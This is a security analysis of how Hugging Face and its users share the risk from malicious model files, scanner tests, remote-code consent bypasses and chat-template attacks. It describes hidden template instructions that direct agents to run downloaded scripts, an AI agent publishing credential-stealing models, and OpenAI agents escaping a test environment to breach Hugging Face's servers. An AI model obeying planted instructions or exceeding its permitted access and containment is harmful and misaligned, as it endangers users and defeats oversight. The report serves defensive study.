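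Fickling's results seem to contradict Trail of Bits' report that the tool passed 99 percent of safe files, probably because the studies tested different settings. Qin and colleagues used the default allowlist, which permits only a few basic Python functions, while Trail of Bits tested a longer list it had built for machine-learning files. Lan and colleagues also used harmless files with custom contents that a strict scanner might reasonably flag, so their false-alarm rates are a poor guide to ordinary models.

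### Tools that restrict loading

PyTorch's restricted reader and PickleBall are loaders rather than scanners, and each uses an allowlist. Both stopped every malicious model in the test by Kellas and colleagues, but also refused some harmless ones.

PyTorch uses much the same list for every model. In the test, it loaded every harmless model from 12 of the 16 software libraries and none from the other four. Some libraries avoid such refusals by turning off the restricted reader. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this, so its users lose the protection without choosing to.

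PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, analyzes each library's source code to list the functions a genuine model would need, and permits only those. This analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library, and users need to repeat it only when the library changes. PickleBall loaded 79.8 percent of the harmless models, compared with 62.3 percent for PyTorch's reader, but it still refused 36 of the 51 models from one popular image-recognition library.

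Qin and colleagues built the scanner DITTO to avoid having to choose between security and convenience. It traces what a pickle would do without running the dangerous steps, then uses a language model to judge whether those steps look like normal loading or an attack. It caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones.

Those are the best results of any scanner in the table, but the researchers tested their own tool on a collection they had assembled. DITTO's results also depend heavily on which language model it uses. When the researchers replaced the default model with GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, mostly simple demonstrations. An attacker might also hide instructions to the language model in the file. DITTO resisted one such attempt, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

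### Why false alarms matter

Malicious models are rare, so even a modest false-alarm rate can produce far more false warnings than real ones. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 pickle files were malicious. At the rates Qin and colleagues measured, Picklescan would flag those 100 along with about 28,700 harmless files, so only about one warning in 290 would be genuine. DITTO would raise about 700 false alarms, so roughly one warning in eight would be genuine.

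JFrog counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious" on the Hub in March 2025, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. It said that users ignore the label, but it offered no data on what users do, and none of these studies measured it. The claim is still plausible, because people who see mostly false warnings have good reason to stop reading them. It weakens the case for labelling files instead of blocking them.

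The scanners may also make people less careful about files that carry no warning. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a hub that runs security scans, such as Hugging Face. The researchers recruited this small sample through social media and personal contacts. But if the result holds more widely, many users trust the scans more than Hugging Face does, judging by its disclaimer.

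## Risks outside the weights file, and who should carry them

A model repository usually contains more than weights. It may hold configuration files, a template for formatting conversations, or Python code, and an attacker can use any of these. Hugging Face leaves much of this risk to users, and for custom code it has a good reason to do so.

### Why the libraries ask first

The code that builds a model has to come from outside the safetensors file. Hugging Face's libraries contain this code for many common designs, but someone who invents a new design may need to publish Python code alongside the weights. No file format can make that code safe, because the model works only if the code runs.

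Hugging Face handles repositories that need their own code with a setting called trust_remote_code, which is off by default. When a user tries to load one, the library stops and links to the file so the user can inspect it. The code should run only if the user turns the setting on.

Hugging Face's *Security Policy* for the Transformers library warns that when you download files uploaded by others, "you expose yourself to risks". It strongly recommends safetensors. It also advises users who need custom code to read the code first and pin the revision, which means loading a specific commit so that later changes to the repository don't affect them.

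This arrangement is sensible. Anyone who installs ordinary software from the internet makes much the same decision, often with less warning. The user also knows things Hugging Face doesn't, such as whether the machine holds anything valuable.

Users have to understand Python well enough to spot an attack, and many don't. The error message also names the setting that makes the error go away, which must tempt anyone in a hurry. Pinning the revision doesn't help if the code was malicious from the start.

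Still, a user who can't judge the code can stay safe by leaving the setting off, as long as the software reliably enforces that choice.

### When leaving the setting off was not enough

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, and people download it about 7 million times a month. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) described three flaws in the library that let a repository run its own code on a user's machine without the user's consent. Zaban and Shani, from the security company Zafran, found two of the flaws, and a GitHub user called Vancir reported the third.

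All three had the same cause. Diffusers checked for custom code at one stage and loaded the model at another, and what it loaded could differ from what it had checked.

Zafran reported its findings on 19 March 2026, and Hugging Face released a corrected version six weeks later, on 30 April, which checks for consent at the point where the library loads any custom code. Users had almost three months to update before Zafran published its full account in late July. This was a reasonable response, and Zaban and Shani report no attacks that used the flaws.

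Transformers had similar problems. *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw that could be exploited during a routine model load. GitLab's advisory database describes the bypass as "invisible to the victim" and recommends updating to version 5.3.0. In the vulnerability database OSV, *PYSEC-2026-2289* (2026) gives the flaw's severity and *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another bypass.

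| Library | Weakness | Severity out of 10 | Versions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusers | Check overlooked a file that the loader treated as code | 8.8 | Before 0.38.0 |
| Diffusers | Owner could change the repository between the check and the download | 7.5 | Before 0.38.0 |
| Diffusers | Check missed code from a second repository or a local copy | 8.8 | Before 0.38.0 |
| Transformers | A model's configuration could bring in code from another repository | 7.8 | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x |
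| Transformers | A model's configuration could override the user's refusal | 7.7 | 5.2.0 |

Some of the company's other advice would have helped. Pinning the revision would have protected users from the second Diffusers flaw, and those who used only trustworthy publishers would rarely have met a malicious repository. But in these versions, even users who left trust_remote_code off needed to read a repository's code, though they had good reason to think they didn't.

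Reading a repository's code before running it does not always protect users either. Zaban and Shani found that in some cases Transformers could fetch a newer version of the code after the user had agreed to run it. The library prints a warning but runs the new code anyway. Hugging Face's security team acknowledged the flaw.

A less serious case is still awkward for the company. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes how some versions saved a repository's code on the user's machine before asking for permission. The library didn't run the code then, but the file stayed there even if the user refused, and it might run later when the user loaded a model they trusted. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, notified Hugging Face on 4 August. By 1 September it had received no statement and knew of no patch. Its data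 file lists Transformers 5.17.0 as a reference from Hugging Face, so the company may have fixed the flaw since.

A different problem came to light in April 2026 in LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library, which loaded pickle data that arrived over a network. Advice about choosing model files doesn't cover this, because the danger comes from whoever can send data to the program. The lapse was odd for a company that had spent years urging people to give up pickle.

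Bugs like these mean that the user's safety depends on Hugging Face's code as well as the user's judgment, though they don't prove that asking for consent is a bad design. Updating fixes the known flaws, but Diffusers often runs inside larger business systems, where the person who chooses a model may not control which version of the library loads it.

### Malware from an AI agent

In November 2026, JFrog found an AI agent publishing malicious models on the Hub. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the first model was disguised as a version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, but its files were a program for stealing passwords and access keys. JFrog is highly confident that the agent built, uploaded and tested the model, though nobody has identified the person directing it.

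The first credentials the program stole came from the agent's own machine. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model, and the program posted the agent's access key and database password to the Hub.

Five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new name. It contained only code and supporting files, with no weights for a pickle scanner to examine, and the Hub showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Nine of them were tests, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

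The case mostly supports Hugging Face's position. The main attack worked only if the user turned on trust_remote_code. The first model also contained malicious pickles and a malicious template, but PyTorch's new default blocks the pickles and Transformers blocks the template. A user with current software who left trust_remote_code off would have been safe.

The missing warning matters most to people who need custom code and are deciding whether to trust it. The Hub could have shown them, without judging the code, that this "model" contained no weights and came from a new account.

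### What a scan of 3.27 million repositories found

People who run language models on their own computers often use GGUF files. According to NobodyWho, a software project for running models locally, a single GGUF file holds what a safetensors repository usually spreads over several files. Besides the weights, it normally includes a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. A template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

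Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported attacks that used this. On 26 November, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times by the next day.

One account had hidden a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control, after the weights in two models' GGUF files. Software that runs these files ignores anything there, so the models worked normally. The account later changed the templates so that the models began every reply with a command, which would unpack and start the trojan if the user ran it. The other account used three models to target AI agents. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added an instruction for any agent able to run commands to download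 and run a script.

Safetensors would have stopped only part of this. Its loader rejects files with extra data at the end, so an attacker could not have appended the trojan to the weights file. But safetensors repositories also have chat templates, stored in a separate file, and an attacker can put the same hidden instructions in them.

GGUF does not carry the same risk as pickle, however. JFrog knows of only one public case in which loading a GGUF file could run an attacker's code, and it affected old versions of a single library. Cornelißen (2026) likewise notes in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that loading the trojan models did not infect a machine. A person had to run the command, or an agent had to follow the hidden instruction and have permission to carry it out.

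### How much the low count proves

The scan found five malicious repositories out of 3.27 million, but most of the 3.27 million could not have contained this kind of attack. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of them held GGUF files, which puts the rate among those at about one in 45,000. That is still very low, and it is decent evidence that these particular attacks were rare on the day of the scan.

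The scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden data in GGUF files, so its results reveal little about other attacks. It did not check for malicious pickles or harmful Python code, and it could not detect a model trained to misbehave. It also covered only what was online that day. Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories that JFrog found just two days earlier, so the count could not include them.

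The count also depends on how an audit defines "malicious". *Canary*, another audit, reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models, or about one in 7,700. It looks for templates that secretly change what a model says, which need not involve malware. It gives little support for its claim of no false positives, but the gap between the two audits' counts shows how much the definition matters.

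The download figure is also a poor measure of harm. Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 "victims" in the headline but explains in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that copies downloaded before 26 November contained the trojan but not the template that triggered it. Nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected, and the number could be close to zero.

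However, the count misses copies on other sites. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November, but a day later Cornelißen found one of the models still available on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it had 173 downloads.

Rare attacks can still expose a gap in the defences. Faisal reports that neither antivirus engines nor pickle scanners flagged the files in Malspark's tests. Cornelißen also points out that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the Hub's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB, and many language models are larger than that.

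The Hub is in a much better position than users to check GGUF templates for hidden instructions. Pillar Security, which demonstrated such instructions in July 2025, says that anyone who reads a template can spot them, but that people don't yet treat templates as code that matters for security. Few users will read the template of every model they try. Most GGUF models are conversions of someone else's model, so the Hub could compare each template with the original and show visitors any difference. This looks manageable, because Pillar Security counted only about 2,600 distinct templates among more than 180,000 models in January 2026.

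### When a repository only looks trustworthy

Advice to use trusted sources assumes that people can recognise them. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. The fake repository included a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows machines. It reached the Hub's list of top trending projects and had more than 200,000 recorded downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

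That is more than 80 times the figure for the five GGUF models, though it may be just as poor a guide to the number of victims. The news site Claw Times reported HiddenLayer's finding that the attackers may have inflated the downloads, and that most of the 667 accounts that "liked" the repository looked automatically generated.

Faked popularity makes it harder to rely on users to be careful, because someone new to the Hub will naturally look at downloads, likes and the trending list, all of which Hugging Face supplies. A user can check whether OpenAI's own website links to the repository, which would have exposed this fake. But only Hugging Face can stop fake accounts from pushing malware up its rankings.

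Some attackers use the Hub without offering a model. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a campaign that steered people towards password-stealing malware. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious software package on a different site, whose operator used the Hub to distribute malware and store stolen data in private datasets. The victims may never have visited Hugging Face, so no advice to its users could have protected them.

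### The July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face's own servers also open files from strangers, including datasets that the Hub processes so visitors can preview them. In July 2026, AI agents used a malicious dataset to run code on those servers, then took credentials that let them reach further into the company's systems.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped from their test environment and guessed that Hugging Face might host material useful for the test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

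According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets and downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. In its own reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, published on 27 July 2026, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test.

Hugging Face found no tampering with public models. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* notes that the agents gained the ability to change the company's source code, but the company's review found no unauthorised changes and its published software packages were intact. This was partly because of the agents' aims. An intruder who wanted to plant malware in a library that millions of people install could have done far more damage with the same access.

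Several parties share the blame for the intrusion. OpenAI failed to contain its agents, and in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) the security expert Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting it. Some Hugging Face users had exposed their access credentials online, and the agents found 14 of these in a public dataset. But Hugging Face's own weaknesses let the agents move from user accounts to its internal systems. The company's list of these weaknesses, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, includes "unsafe dataset processing" and overly broad access. Hugging Face admitted that a capable human could have exploited the same flaws.

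### What the company changed afterwards

In its July disclosure, Hugging Face concluded that companies like itself must now treat their data and models as "a first-class attack surface". This means guarding against hostile datasets and models as seriously as against any other way into their systems.

The measures in the disclosure all concern Hugging Face's own systems. The company closed the routes that had let datasets run code, replaced stolen credentials, tightened controls on its servers and sped up its alerts. It asked users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. It did not promise to block more files or take on more responsibility for what people download.

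So the division of responsibility did not change. Even Hugging Face's duty to protect its own servers was not new, since the company had said in 2024 that it had isolated and hardened the systems that run models. The intrusion showed that it had not protected its dataset processing well enough.

The repair is harder to reconcile with the company's advice to users. Hugging Face removed the routes by which a dataset could run code, rather than telling its engineers to choose datasets more carefully, because a service that constantly opens strangers' files can't depend on someone spotting every bad one. People who try out many models are in a similar position, with less expertise and fewer tools. Hugging Face can't remove custom code from their machines without breaking some models, but it can make sure that custom code doesn't run when they have refused it.
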